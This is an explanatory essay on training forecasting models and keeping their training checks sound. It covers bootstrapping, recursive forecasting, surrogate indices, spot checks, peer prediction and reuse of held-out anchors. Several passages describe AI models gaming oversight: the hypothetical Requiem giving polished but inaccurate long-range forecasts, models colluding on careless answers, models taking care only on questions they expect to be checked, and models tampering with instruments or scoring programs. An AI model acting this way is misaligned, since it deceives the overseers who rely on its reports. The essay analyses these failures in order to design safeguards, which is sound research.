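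The number of outcomes needed to catch a false but coherent forecaster depends on how far its forecasts are from the correct ones. If the correct forecast for each of three independent events is 90% and the mirror image gives 10%, all three events will happen 73% of the time, but the mirror image's forecasts imply only a 0.1% chance of that. Detecting a coherent forecaster that gives 60% when the correct forecast is 70% still takes about 320 outcomes, as calculated earlier, however many monthly forecasts came before them.

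## Training long-horizon forecasts from short-horizon ones

The martingale condition can serve as a training target as well as a test. Even if a question won't resolve for ten years, a trainer can compare this month's forecast with next month's and train the model to reduce the difference. This method, called bootstrapping, uses the later forecast instead of the outcome as the target for the earlier one. The outcome is the target only for the last forecast before the question resolves.

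### One link at a time

The standard method is temporal-difference learning, a foundation of modern reinforcement learning. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, trace it to Richard Sutton, who observed in 1988 that successive predictions should be consistent over time and proposed training on the differences between them. The update is

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,].$$

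Here s is the current situation, s′ the next one, and V the estimated value of each. The reward received in between is r, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. A monthly forecast earns no reward before the question resolves and needs no discount, so r = 0 and γ = 1, which leaves

$$p_t\leftarrow p_t+\alpha\,(p_{t+1}-p_t).$$

If the model's forecast was 40% in May and 50% in June, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the May forecast to 41%. With a language model, the trainer adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a slightly higher probability when given only May's information. Like an anchored answer, the June forecast has to stay fixed during this step so that training doesn't pull it towards the May forecast, which was based on less information.

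A single update may well move a good forecast in the wrong direction, since June's news could have been a fluke. Over many questions these errors average out, and the May forecasts settle at the average of the June forecasts, as the martingale condition requires.

Information about outcomes moves backwards through the chain. Suppose three similar questions resolve to "yes" one after another, all forecasts start at 50%, and the learning rate is 0.5.

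| | Three months before | Two months before | One month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the first question | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| After the second | 50% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| After the third | 56.25% | 75% | 93.75% |

The earliest forecast doesn't change until the third question. At this rate, the first forecast in a ten-year chain of 120 monthly forecasts wouldn't change until the 120th question. Trainers can speed this up by starting each update at the end of the chain or by going over stored forecasts repeatedly.

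The targets also move as the model learns, which can make training unstable. According to *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018), researchers in the 1990s proved that the method converges under certain conditions and found examples where it diverges when those conditions aren't met. A common remedy is to compute the targets with an older copy of the model and refresh that copy only occasionally. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) reports that this delay consistently improved predictions of when an event will happen across datasets and time horizons, and that the length of the delay matters.

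### Scoring every date against the outcome

If the outcome is already known, the trainer can use it as the target for every forecast in the series. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the Monte Carlo approach. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the language model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the Forecast-Dojo dataset. The model forecast each event on about four dates, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. Each time, it searched the news available by that date and gave a probability for every possible answer. The reward was the Brier score against the final outcome.

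For comparison, they trained a second version on one date per event. On test events from March to May 2026, the Brier score was 0.668 with one date and 0.626 with several, and the benefit was largest for early forecasts. This Brier score sums squared errors over all possible answers, so it can't be compared with the earlier yes-or-no figures.

| Time before the question closed | Improvement in Brier score from training on several dates |
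|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Both versions had the same training budget at each step. But over an equal number of steps, the single-date version would train on each task about four times as often, and repetition can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. So part of the gain may come from avoiding repetition rather than from learning how forecasts should change over time.

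Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from stating better probabilities. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. The trained model also found more useful articles, but these improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. The experiment also confirmed that dividing rewards by their spread within a group, as the original GRPO does, makes probabilities worse while hardly changing how often the top answer is right.

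In a third version, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next, but this didn't help (0.630). Ye and colleagues suggest that the model had little incentive to write useful notes, because training rewarded each forecast separately and gave no reward for notes that improved later forecasts.

Scoring against outcomes avoids errors in the later forecasts, but the four forecasts for an event share one outcome, so the 3,965 tasks contain at most 1,028 independent results. The method also provides no training signal for ten years on a question about 2036.

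### When the next forecast is a better target than the outcome

Bootstrapping can be worthwhile even after the outcome is known, because a later forecast is often a less noisy target than the outcome. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a question asked in December about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June. Suppose an engine test in February has a 60% chance of success, and the flight has a 90% chance of succeeding if the test succeeds and a 20% chance if it fails. The right forecast in December is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

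If the trainer uses the outcome as the target, the target is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The correct February forecast is 0.9 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7², or about 0.12. Both targets average 62%, but with the February forecast the trainer needs only about half as many similar questions to reach the same precision. Lee and colleagues report simulations in which an intermediate market price was the best target for an earlier forecast.

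They propose using the model's own later forecasts where no market exists, including for questions that may never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT had a good effect on English teaching. The model's later answer is made with hindsight, even if nobody can write a rule for resolving the question. They warn that the later forecasts may be too noisy to help if the model is a poor forecaster, and they don't train a model to test the idea.

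The February forecast is a good target only if the model has had data to learn it from. Cheikhi and Russo show when training on such a target works, using the example of a shop that tests 100 designs for a web page. Visitors to any design can click through to the same checkout page, where a few of them buy. The direct approach counts the sales from each design. Temporal-difference learning uses checkout visitors from all 100 designs to estimate the share who buy, then multiplies that share by each design's click rate.

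Suppose 1,000 people see each design, 5% click, and 10% of those buy. Each design then produces about five sales, so a direct estimate of its sales rate has a typical error of about 45%. The indirect estimate uses 50 clicks per design and 5,000 checkout visits in total, which reduces the error to about 14%.

Bootstrapping reduces error by pooling cases that reach the same later situation from different starting points. Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the ratio of its mean squared error to that of the direct approach equals the share of cases in each later situation that came through the starting point of interest, taken as a weighted average over the later situations that matter. If that share is a tenth, bootstrapping has a tenth of the direct approach's mean squared error. If every starting point leads to its own separate series of situations, the ratio is 1 and the two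 methods give identical estimates.

In one of their simulations, with 120 steps, bootstrapping reduced the squared error about fivefold. It reduced the squared error in the estimated difference between two starting points by up to a hundredfold, because both estimates use the same later values and the errors in those values cancel. This would help a forecaster compare two policies.

Forecasting questions don't obviously share situations in this way. For example, two companies facing bankruptcy in different industries may not count as the same situation. Bootstrapping doesn't help if the model treats every news history as unique, and it biases the forecasts if the model pools histories that lead to different futures. In the shop, a design that tricks people into clicking would bring in visitors who rarely buy, and the pooled checkout rate would overstate how often they do. Cheikhi and Russo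 leave open how to balance the two risks.

### Measured savings

Maystre and Russo, in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* (2022), tested bootstrapping for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Their method trains the prediction at each visit towards the prediction at the next visit, shifted by one step. The main alternative, landmarking, trains the prediction at every visit on the time the patient survived, much as AlphaBet trains every forecast on the final outcome.

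In a simulation, each of many treatments made patients either healthy, with a 2% risk of the event per step, or sick, with a 4% risk. The researchers observed only ten patients per treatment, for at most five steps. Bootstrapping ranked the treatments more accurately as the researchers added more of them, even though each still had only ten patients. Every added patient improved the estimates for the two shared states, but landmarking couldn't use this information.

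The results on other data were more mixed:

| Data | Result of bootstrapping |
|---|---|
| Simulated random walks | Same accuracy as landmarking from far fewer sequences |
| 312 patients with a rare liver disease | More accurate than landmarking, even with all the training data |
| 467 patients with HIV | Better than landmarking, but ranked patients no better than a model using only the first visit |

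Maystre and Russo describe the saving on the random walks as "less than 4× fewer samples", so the exact factor is unclear. They attribute the weak HIV result to the data, which tracked only one measurement that changed over time, the count of a type of immune cell. Little new information arrived between visits, so the later predictions added little.

In theory, bootstrapping saves the most data when events are rare. Suppose a disaster requires four stages, each with a 10% chance of leading to the next, so that one case in 10,000 ends in disaster. Following 1,000 cases from each stage gives an estimate with a typical error of about 19%. Counting disasters directly would take about 280,000 cases to reach the same precision. Cheng and Weare (2024) prove a general version of this result in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. In the systems they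 study, the data needed for direct counting can grow exponentially with the number of situations, while bootstrapping needs only polynomially more. Bootstrapping can also learn from records much shorter than the typical wait for the event.

The proof assumes a fixed list of situations that the observer can recognise, with ordinary steps leading from one to the next. An event that arrives in a single unlikely jump has no intermediate stages to learn from. None of these results involves a language model reading news, so the size of the saving in that setting is unknown.

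### Recursive forecasting

In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun uses the later forecast as an incentive, rather than as a source of information as above. Arun is concerned about myopic fitness-seekers, which are models that mainly care about reward, or some other form of success, within a short period after they answer.

Arun imagines a model called Requiem, whose forecasts for the next few weeks are excellent. In August 2032, its users ask about the presidential election in November. The answer is polished and persuasive but proves inaccurate, even on points the model should have gotten right. During training, forecasts that took longer than about a month to resolve were graded immediately on how good they looked, so the model learned to make long-range forecasts that looked good, although it was capable of better ones.

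The proposed remedy is to break the question into steps that the developers can score soon after each answer.

| Date | What the developers ask | What they score the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast in September about your October forecast? | The answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What will you predict on 7 October? | The answer on 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win? | The result on 7 November |

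The model's best strategy is to forecast honestly. In October its reward depends on the actual result, so its best answer is its true belief. In September its reward depends on its October forecast, so its best answer is an unbiased guess at that forecast, and the same reasoning applies in August. Suppose the model thinks in September that its honest October forecast is equally likely to be 70% or 40%. Answering 55% gives an expected squared error of 0.0225, while a more confident answer of 80% gives 0.085.

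Without the final step, a model could answer 80% every month and have no error, regardless of who wins. Once the last answer is scored against the result, an October model whose estimate is 70% lowers its expected reward by answering 80%, so the September model can no longer rely on October's answer being 80%.

This is almost the same calculation as temporal-difference learning, and Arun compares the two in an appendix. Temporal-difference learning improves forecasts through repeated updates, whereas in recursive forecasting the developers explain the scheme to a model that already forecasts well. The explanation itself is supposed to give the model a reason to aim at the truth, possibly before any training. Training on the scores would also make the model a better forecaster.

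Arun reports no experiment. The proposal works only if the final outcome is trustworthy and developers keep control of the rewards until the last step. A model that expects somebody else to control the rewards will forecast whatever that party would reward, so the method is least suitable for questions about whether AI systems will escape human control.

The model also has to believe that the developers will carry out the scheme. If it thinks the question is only a test, the later scores give it no reason to be accurate, and it may give answers that look good immediately. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping such commitments, and thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time.

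Finally, the forecasts shouldn't become targets for optimisation. If a developer trains a second model to make the forecaster predict that the second model will pass its safety audits, that model may learn to fool the audits, and the forecaster would be right to predict success. Forecasts that influence their own outcomes cause a similar problem.

The scheme also helps only with models that aim for reward or something close to it. Next month's comparison gives no incentive to a model that aims only to please the person it is talking to.

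### How a small bias compounds

A chain can turn a small bias into a large one. In a footnote, Arun considers a model that maximises its expected reward plus a bias term c·k·p, where p is its forecast, c is the direction of the bias and k its strength on that question. With a squared-error reward, and m for the value the model expects to be scored against, it chooses p to maximise

$$-(p-m)^2+c\,k\,p .$$

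(The full expected reward also includes the variance of the target, but this doesn't depend on p.) Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(p − m) + ck = 0, so

$$p=m+\frac{ck}{2}.$$

In the last month, m is the true probability, and the forecast is too high by ck/2. A month earlier, the forecast is scored against that inflated one, which adds another ck/2. After n links, the bias is n·ck/2. If ck = 0.04, each month adds 0.02, so a forecast made a year ahead is too high by 0.24. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the forecast is 74% a year ahead and reaches 100% at 25 months ahead.

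The same model scored directly against the outcome would be off by only 0.02 at any distance. Longer links also reduce the accumulated error. Ten yearly links would add 0.20 over a decade, but a model that optimizes only for the next month won't respond to a score that arrives in a year.

Arun notes that the bias grows exponentially under the log score. This happens because the log score punishes small changes less near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The equivalent calculation gives p = m + ck·p(1 − p), so each link multiplies a small probability by about 1/(1 − ck). With ck = 0.04, a correct forecast of 1% becomes about 1.6% over 12 links and, if no news arrives in the meantime, about 57% over 120 links.

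Some errors enter only once. If the model can't tell who will win, that ignorance affects its October forecast, but the earlier forecasts still predict the October forecast correctly. Arun expects errors to compound only when a distortion applies again at every step.

Training works against this compounding, because each biased forecast misses its target. The August forecast is on average 0.02 higher than the September forecasts, and the training loss, which doesn't include the model's bias term, penalises the difference. But the signal is weak, because a bias of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the expected squared error. If news typically moves forecasts by five percentage points a month, detecting the bias at one link takes about 24 independent questions. Whether training removes the bias depends, as Arun says, on how strong it is and how efficiently the model learns.

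The last link matters most. Training the first 11 links of a 12-link chain to match one another would remove 0.22 of the 0.24, and only outcomes can correct the remaining 0.02. If the final forecasts were 20 points too high instead, perfect training on the earlier links would make every forecast in the chain 20 points too high.

### The outcome that arrives in ten years

If a question asked in October 2026 is about October 2036, the last link in its chain of forecasts can't be scored until 2036. Until then, the forecasts can only be trained to match each other, so the model has to learn the later links from other questions.

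One source is questions with different deadlines. Over the next year, questions due in 2036 will show how forecasts change between ten and nine years ahead, questions due in 2035 will show how they change between nine and eight, and so on, down to questions due in 2027, which will supply outcomes for the last link. A single year of forecasts can in principle cover all ten links. Demographers similarly calculate life expectancy by combining this year's death rates at every age, rather than waiting to see how long this year's babies live.

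Life expectancy calculated this way is wrong if death rates change, and forecasts chained from short-horizon ones have the same weakness. Suppose that 95% of a group of companies survive each year. Chaining ten such years gives a 60% chance of surviving the decade. If conditions worsen and the true annual rate is 90%, the chance is only 35%. The ten-year forecast is off by 25 points because every yearly estimate was five points too high and the errors compounded.

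A trainer could also use older questions, for example by asking about 2026 using only news from 2016, and score every link. But a current model's training data may already contain the answers, and 2016 may be a poor guide to the next decade. Either way, the trainer must assume that the links learned from other questions will still hold when this question reaches them.

### The surrogate index

Economists have studied the same assumption in estimating the long-term effects of policies. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, wanted to know how a job training programme in California affected employment over nine years without waiting nine years. Their method takes older data that contain both early and late outcomes and fits a prediction

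$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\,],$$

where Y is the long-term outcome, S the early outcomes and X what was known about each person beforehand. The researcher then computes this prediction for everyone in the new experiment and compares the averages for people in and out of the programme.

In the California data, employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the nine-year data, for the same reason that a later forecast can be a less noisy target than an outcome. The researchers could confirm the estimate only because the nine-year results already existed.

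The method needs a properly run experiment and two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. Surrogacy means that, once the early outcomes and background are known, knowing whether a person took part in the programme does not further improve a prediction of the long-term outcome. Comparability means that the relation between early and late outcomes is the same in the old data and the new experiment. In a chain of forecasts, surrogacy corresponds to treating different histories as the same situation, and comparability to assuming that the world stays similar.

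If surrogacy fails, the predicted effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose that in the old data, 80% of people with a job after 18 months, and 40% of those without one, are employed nine years later. A programme raises early employment from 50% to 70%, so the index predicts a rise in long-term employment from 60% to 68%. But suppose the programme pushed people into temporary work, so only 60% of its participants with early jobs are still employed nine years later. Long-term employment then falls from 60% to 54%.

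Online companies have tested such predictions more often than anyone else, since they can run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. The experts largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months supported the same decision 95% of the time.

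The exceptions tended to involve content quality. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others on most measures, but after two years they were less active. A forecaster trained on the short-term and long-term effects of ordinary product changes would probably have missed this reversal.

The experts also expected predictions fitted to ordinary historical data to be biased, because heavy use of a service both now and later often has causes unrelated to any change in the product, such as people having more free time. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, several methods of this kind gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) also reports a clear violation of surrogacy in experimental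 data. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for learning such predictions or checking them.

Most of these experiments lasted two years or less, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for 2036. But they do suggest a test that takes only a year. The trainer can build year-ahead forecasts from monthly links alone, then compare them with the outcomes and with forecasts trained directly on outcomes. In the earlier example, the chained forecasts would average 74% for events that happen half the time, and a few dozen independent questions would be enough to reveal the error. If a chain fails after 12 links, the trainer should not extend it to 120, though a chain that passes could still fail over ten years.

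## Random checks and the reuse of anchors

So far, anchors have served mainly as evidence about which solution is true. Once they also determine a learner's reward, the learner can do well on them without becoming accurate elsewhere. It can take care only where a check is likely, or it can fit anchors that the trainer reuses. Economists have studied the first problem in people who grade or label for pay, and statisticians have studied the second in data analysis and machine learning contests.

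### How often to check

A spot check compares a randomly chosen answer with a trusted one and rewards the learner accordingly. Suppose care costs the learner c per answer, and careful work earns D more than careless work, on average, when the trainer checks it. If the trainer checks a share p of the answers and pays a constant amount for the rest, care brings in pD and costs c. It is worthwhile when

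$$p\ge\frac{c}{D}.$$

With c = 1 and D = 20, checking 5% of answers is enough. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement.

Deterring carelessness takes more checks as the number of answers grows, because deterrence depends on the share of answers checked. A 5% rate means 50 checks on 1,000 answers and 50,000 on a million. By contrast, the number of anchors needed to expose a false solution doesn't depend on how many questions there are.

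The gap D also depends on how the trainer scores a check. Suppose 90% of cases are "good", and a careful learner and the trusted rater are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The careful learner's answers match the rater's in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A learner that always answers "good" also matches in 82% of cases. If the trainer rewards matches, D is zero and no check rate gives the learner a reason to answer carefully.

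One remedy is to compare the learner's answer on one case with the rater's answer on an unrelated case, which estimates how often they match by chance, and subtract that rate from the learner's ordinary match rate. Always answering "good" then scores 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. Careful answers match on unrelated cases about 70% of the time, so they score about 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12.

### Paying for agreement on unchecked answers

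A trainer could make use of the unchecked answers by paying for agreement among them, much as consistency training does. Let a be the extra amount that a coordinated group of careless learners earns on unchecked answers, compared with a careful group. The careful group comes out ahead when pD − (1 − p)a ≥ c, or

$$p\ge\frac{c+a}{D+a}.$$

With a = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the required rate rises from 5% to 3/22, or 13.6%.

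To see where *a* could come from, suppose two graders are each paid 10 when their answers match, and the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. Careful graders who are right 89% of the time match each other about 80% of the time and earn about 8 on average. Careless graders can always match and earn 10 with no effort if they all answer "yes" to long essays and "no" to short ones. If length is unrelated to quality, a careful grader and a careless one match half the time and each earn 5 on average.

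| Aim of the checks | Pay for unchecked answers | Check rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make care each grader's best choice, whatever the others do | Constant | 5% |
| Keep a careful group careful | For agreement | 0% |
| Make a careful group better off than a careless one | For agreement | 13.6% |
| Persuade one grader to leave a careless group | For agreement | 24% |

Paying for agreement is attractive because it can keep a careful group careful without any checks, as the second row shows. When everyone else is careful, a grader who stops taking care loses 3 in agreement pay and saves only 1 in effort. But once the group has become careless, a grader who starts taking care loses 5 in agreement pay and also has to put in the effort.

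### What Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved

Peer prediction is economists' term for paying people based on how their reports relate to each other. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analysed it for students who grade one another's essays. Earlier designers had tried to make honest, careful grading the most profitable arrangement for everybody, but their proofs assumed that each student observes only one thing about an essay. Gao and colleagues added a second signal that every student can see without effort, such as the essay's length or formatting.

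They considered schemes that work for any group of three or more graders and don't require the designer to know how the graders' observations are distributed. They proved that for every such scheme, there are settings in which all the graders are better off being careless. If the free signal follows the same statistical pattern across graders as their careful judgements, the scheme has no basis for rewarding the two differently, and graders who report the free signal save the effort. The rewards can differ only if the scheme includes some comparison with trusted grades.

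Their main theorem compares two ways of paying graders for unchecked answers when such checks are added: paying for agreement and paying a constant. It assumes that if effort were free and there were no checks, careless agreement would be stable and would pay every grader at least as much as careful grading. Under that assumption, paying for agreement never needs fewer checks than paying a constant. Constant pay also gives a stronger guarantee, since it makes care each grader's best choice whatever the others do, while paying for agreement only makes careful grading the outcome that every grader prefers.

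The proof relies on several further assumptions:

- Graders maximise their average reward and use the same strategy on every essay.
- Payments add up across essays.
- The reward for a checked answer is the same under both schemes and large enough to cover the cost of care.

Gao and colleagues verified the condition for schemes from 12 earlier papers, which covered every scheme of this kind they knew of. They assumed that the free signal takes each possible value equally often. The paper's subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", but the theorem allows ties. One scheme pays more for agreement on rare answers, and they calculated that it pays careful and careless groups the same. In that case a = 0, so the formula above gives c/D again.

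Gao and colleagues report that people answered truthfully in some peer prediction experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another. They also report that a constant reward with spot checks worked well over three years in a large university class.

### The reply

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, rate a peer prediction scheme by the share of answers a trainer would have to check to motivate people equally well. A rating of 1 means the scheme works as well as checking every answer, and 0 means it works no better than paying at random. In their simulations, 50 workers each labelled 50 items, and the workers with the best scores earned the most. To sustain moderately high effort, two simple agreement schemes did better than checking 60% of answers, and three more elaborate schemes did slightly worse than checking 50%. All five did poorly when effort was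 low, because a worker's peers then provide little information.

They give three reasons why their results differ from those of Gao and colleagues. Payments in the earlier model add up across items, whereas tournaments usually motivate people more for the same money. The earlier model also fixes the reward for a checked answer, although a designer could raise it and check less often. Finally, it assumes that careless graders all see the same signal. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem's condition already implies a rating of 0, so its conclusion is unsurprising.

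The second objection is correct, since raising D from 20 to 100 lowers c/D from 5% to 1%. But it doesn't justify peer prediction, because the larger reward also lowers the rate needed with constant pay. The third matters most for Xu and colleagues' simulations, in which careless workers answer at random and independently of each other. Those workers have nothing to coordinate on, so the high ratings don't apply where workers share a signal that takes little effort to observe. Xu and colleagues concede that such signals are common and that the criticism may therefore be very strong. Their example is people who rate a chatbot's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is much easier than checking whether they are true.

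### From paid graders to trained models

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, without the model weighing its effort against the chance of a check. Care is a disadvantage only if the trainer penalises or limits long reasoning. With c = 0 and a constant reward, any check rate above zero favours care on average. But with a reward for agreement and a = 2, the careful group still needs a check rate of 2/22, or 9.1%, to earn more reward.

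Coordination is also easier for a model than for people, because a model's attempts at a problem all come from the same network and share its shortcuts. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model ended up giving almost every problem the same answer. *TTRL*-style training rewards agreement on every answer and checks none of them, so its check rate is zero, well below what the formula requires.

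However, the theorem compares final arrangements, while training moves in small steps from wherever the model starts. If nearly all of a model's attempts are careful, an occasional careless one disagrees with them and gets a lower reward, as in the second row of the table. Training may then never reach the careless arrangement, even though it would get a higher reward. If the model starts with a strong shared shortcut, the 24% in the last row is the better guide.

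In training, raising the reward for checked answers lets the trainer use fewer labels but makes updates noisier. Checking 5% of answers with D = 20 gives the same average incentive as checking 1% with D = 100, but the variance of the reward is about five times as large in the second case.

Logical constraints differ from simple agreement because the trainer knows how the answers should be related. A model that answers "yes" to every long question will contradict itself when a question and its negation are equally long. So a can be negative, in which case the consistency reward reduces the number of checks needed. With c = 1, D = 20 and a = −0.5, the required rate is 0.5/19.5, or 2.6%. This case is outside the theorem's condition. But a can also be positive, because a widely shared misconception can satisfy every constraint, while an honest model that makes occasional mistakes breaks a few.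 A trainer can estimate a for a known shortcut, such as answering 50% to everything, by comparing its consistency reward with that of a model trained on correct answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Its theorems show that a participant who deceives alone ends up worse off. They don't cover collusion, which worried Gao and colleagues and which the paper largely leaves to future work.

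### Choosing checks after the answers are in

The formulas assume that the learner can't predict which answers the trainer will check. The simplest way to ensure this is to store the answers first and then choose at random which ones to check.

This order also lets the trainer use the answers to decide what to check. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) proved in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* that this can reduce the work of trusted graders. In their model, assignments are either good or bad, and a student earns a reward only when a trusted grader checks the student's grade and agrees with it. Suppose 80% of assignments are good, everyone's judgement is right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 20 times the effort of grading carefully. With one student per assignment and a fixed rate, the trusted grader must check 62.5% of grades. If the rate can depend on the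 grade, checking 36% of the "bad" grades and 13% of the "good" ones is enough, or 19% overall. Checking "bad" grades more often raises the expected reward for finding bad work, which makes always answering "good" less attractive.

In a training run with thousands of steps, experts can't label each batch after the model has answered, so trainers have to collect labels in advance for a random sample of the questions. This can work as well as labelling afterwards if nothing the model reads shows which questions have labels. It fails if, for example, only the labelled questions come from a textbook.

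Even partial recognition of anchors makes random checks much less effective. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions are anchors, and the model can pick out 1,000 questions that look like anchors, 400 of which are. The check rate is 40% in that group and only 1.1% among the other 9,000. With c = 1 and D = 20, care is worthwhile only in the first group. If careful answers are right 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, accuracy is 88% on the anchors but 63.5% overall. To make care worthwhile in the second group, the trainer would need 450 anchors there instead of 100.

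Future outcomes satisfy the rule about order if the model can't influence them or their measurement, because they don't exist yet when it commits to a forecast. But the model can tell from a question's date whether the trainer will score its answer, since a question about next month will resolve during training and one about 2050 won't. Recursive forecasting would help because it gives distant questions an early score too.

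### How repeated scores give away the answers

A learner can overfit to reused anchors even when they are hidden among other cases. Suppose a trainer scores each version of a model on the same 299 yes-or-no anchors and reports the exact score. A learner that knows nothing about the questions can submit random answers many times, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote on each question. The vote combines their small advantages over chance into a higher score on the anchors.

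| Random submissions | Expected score of the best one | Expected score of the combined answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 63% | 50% |
| 300 | 58% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 85% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack on the leaderboards of machine learning contests. They simulated it on 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker didn't know which 4,000 counted, but still raised the public score well above chance. Accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at about 50%.

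Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each new attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. It can happen without an attacker. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 features of random noise and a random label. The analyst selected 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A trainer who tries many values of λ, or stops training when the anchor score peaks, makes the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

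### Two ways to reuse anchors safely

Both groups propose revealing less about the held-back cases. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout. If the gap is below a threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. With a threshold of four percentage points, for example, scores of 92% in training and 90% on the holdout would usually return 92%. Scores of 97% and 88% would return a score close to 88% and use one unit of the budget. The method stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

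To answer m questions within an error of τ, with a budget of B and a failure probability of β, the size of holdout that suffices grows as

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\bigl(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\bigr)}\right\}.$$

The number of questions matters only through its logarithm, so asking many has little effect as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method can handle only about n² bad hypotheses.

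Under the proof's settings, answering 1,000 questions with an error of at most ten points, a budget of ten and 95% confidence would take about 17 million anchors. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those settings for direct use. In their experiment, much looser settings prevented the overfitting with 10,000 cases, and the analyst could still find real patterns when the data contained some.

The method suits a model that does about as well on new cases as on its training anchors. A large model that has memorised its training anchors scores 100% on them, so almost every question reveals a gap and the budget soon runs out. The guarantee also holds for other first guesses, so the trainer could instead use the score on a second labelled set that stays out of the loss.

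Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports only the best score so far. When a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point and a best score of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% changes nothing, while one that scores 81.4% raises the reported score to 81%. The reported score can rise at most about 100 times between 0% and 100%, so submitters learn little even from a very long series of submissions.

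When a contest reports full scores, the attack can produce an error proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$ after k submissions on n anchors. The Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Blum and Hardt's bound requires about 43,000 anchors to keep the reported best score within ten points of the truth over 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence. If the trainer had fixed all 1,000 models before seeing any scores, about 530 anchors would be enough. The bound covers the worst possible series of submissions, but in the simulated attack the Ladder's error stayed small with 4,000 anchors.

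Reuse is sometimes harmless even without these precautions. When Blum and Hardt re-examined a real contest with 1,785 scored submissions and 3,600 public labels, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule. Trainers who run many searches in parallel lose this protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so ten teams with their own leaderboards on one set of anchors would need about ten times as many.

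Neither method protects anchors used in the loss, because training on a case reveals its label and not just an overall score. A large model can memorise such a case after a few passes, so the trainer has to retire it, or at least stop treating success on it as evidence. The trainer can still get several uses from each anchor, first to audit a finished model, then to choose between later versions, and finally as training data, but can't reverse that order. A supply of 1,200 expert labels is enough for four audits with 299 unused anchors each. Forecasters can replenish their supply more easily, since new questions resolve every day.

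## Measurements and outcomes the model can influence

Secret, random checks keep a model from predicting which answers the trainer will check, but the model may still be able to change what a check finds. The earlier calculations assumed that it has no influence over an anchor's answer. Under that assumption, if a false solution is wrong on 1% of cases, 299 random anchors have a 95% chance of exposing it. If the model can make the anchor agree with its wrong answer in 90% of those cases, only 0.1% of anchors can expose the false solution, and the trainer needs 2,995 for the same 95% chance. If the model can do this in all of those cases, the anchors can't expose the false solution, however many the trainer uses.

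A model can influence a measurement by tampering with the instrument so that it gives a favorable reading even when the claim being checked is false. It can influence an outcome by publishing a forecast that changes the event it predicts. It can also alter the program that turns readings and outcomes into a score. Each of these problems needs a different safeguard.

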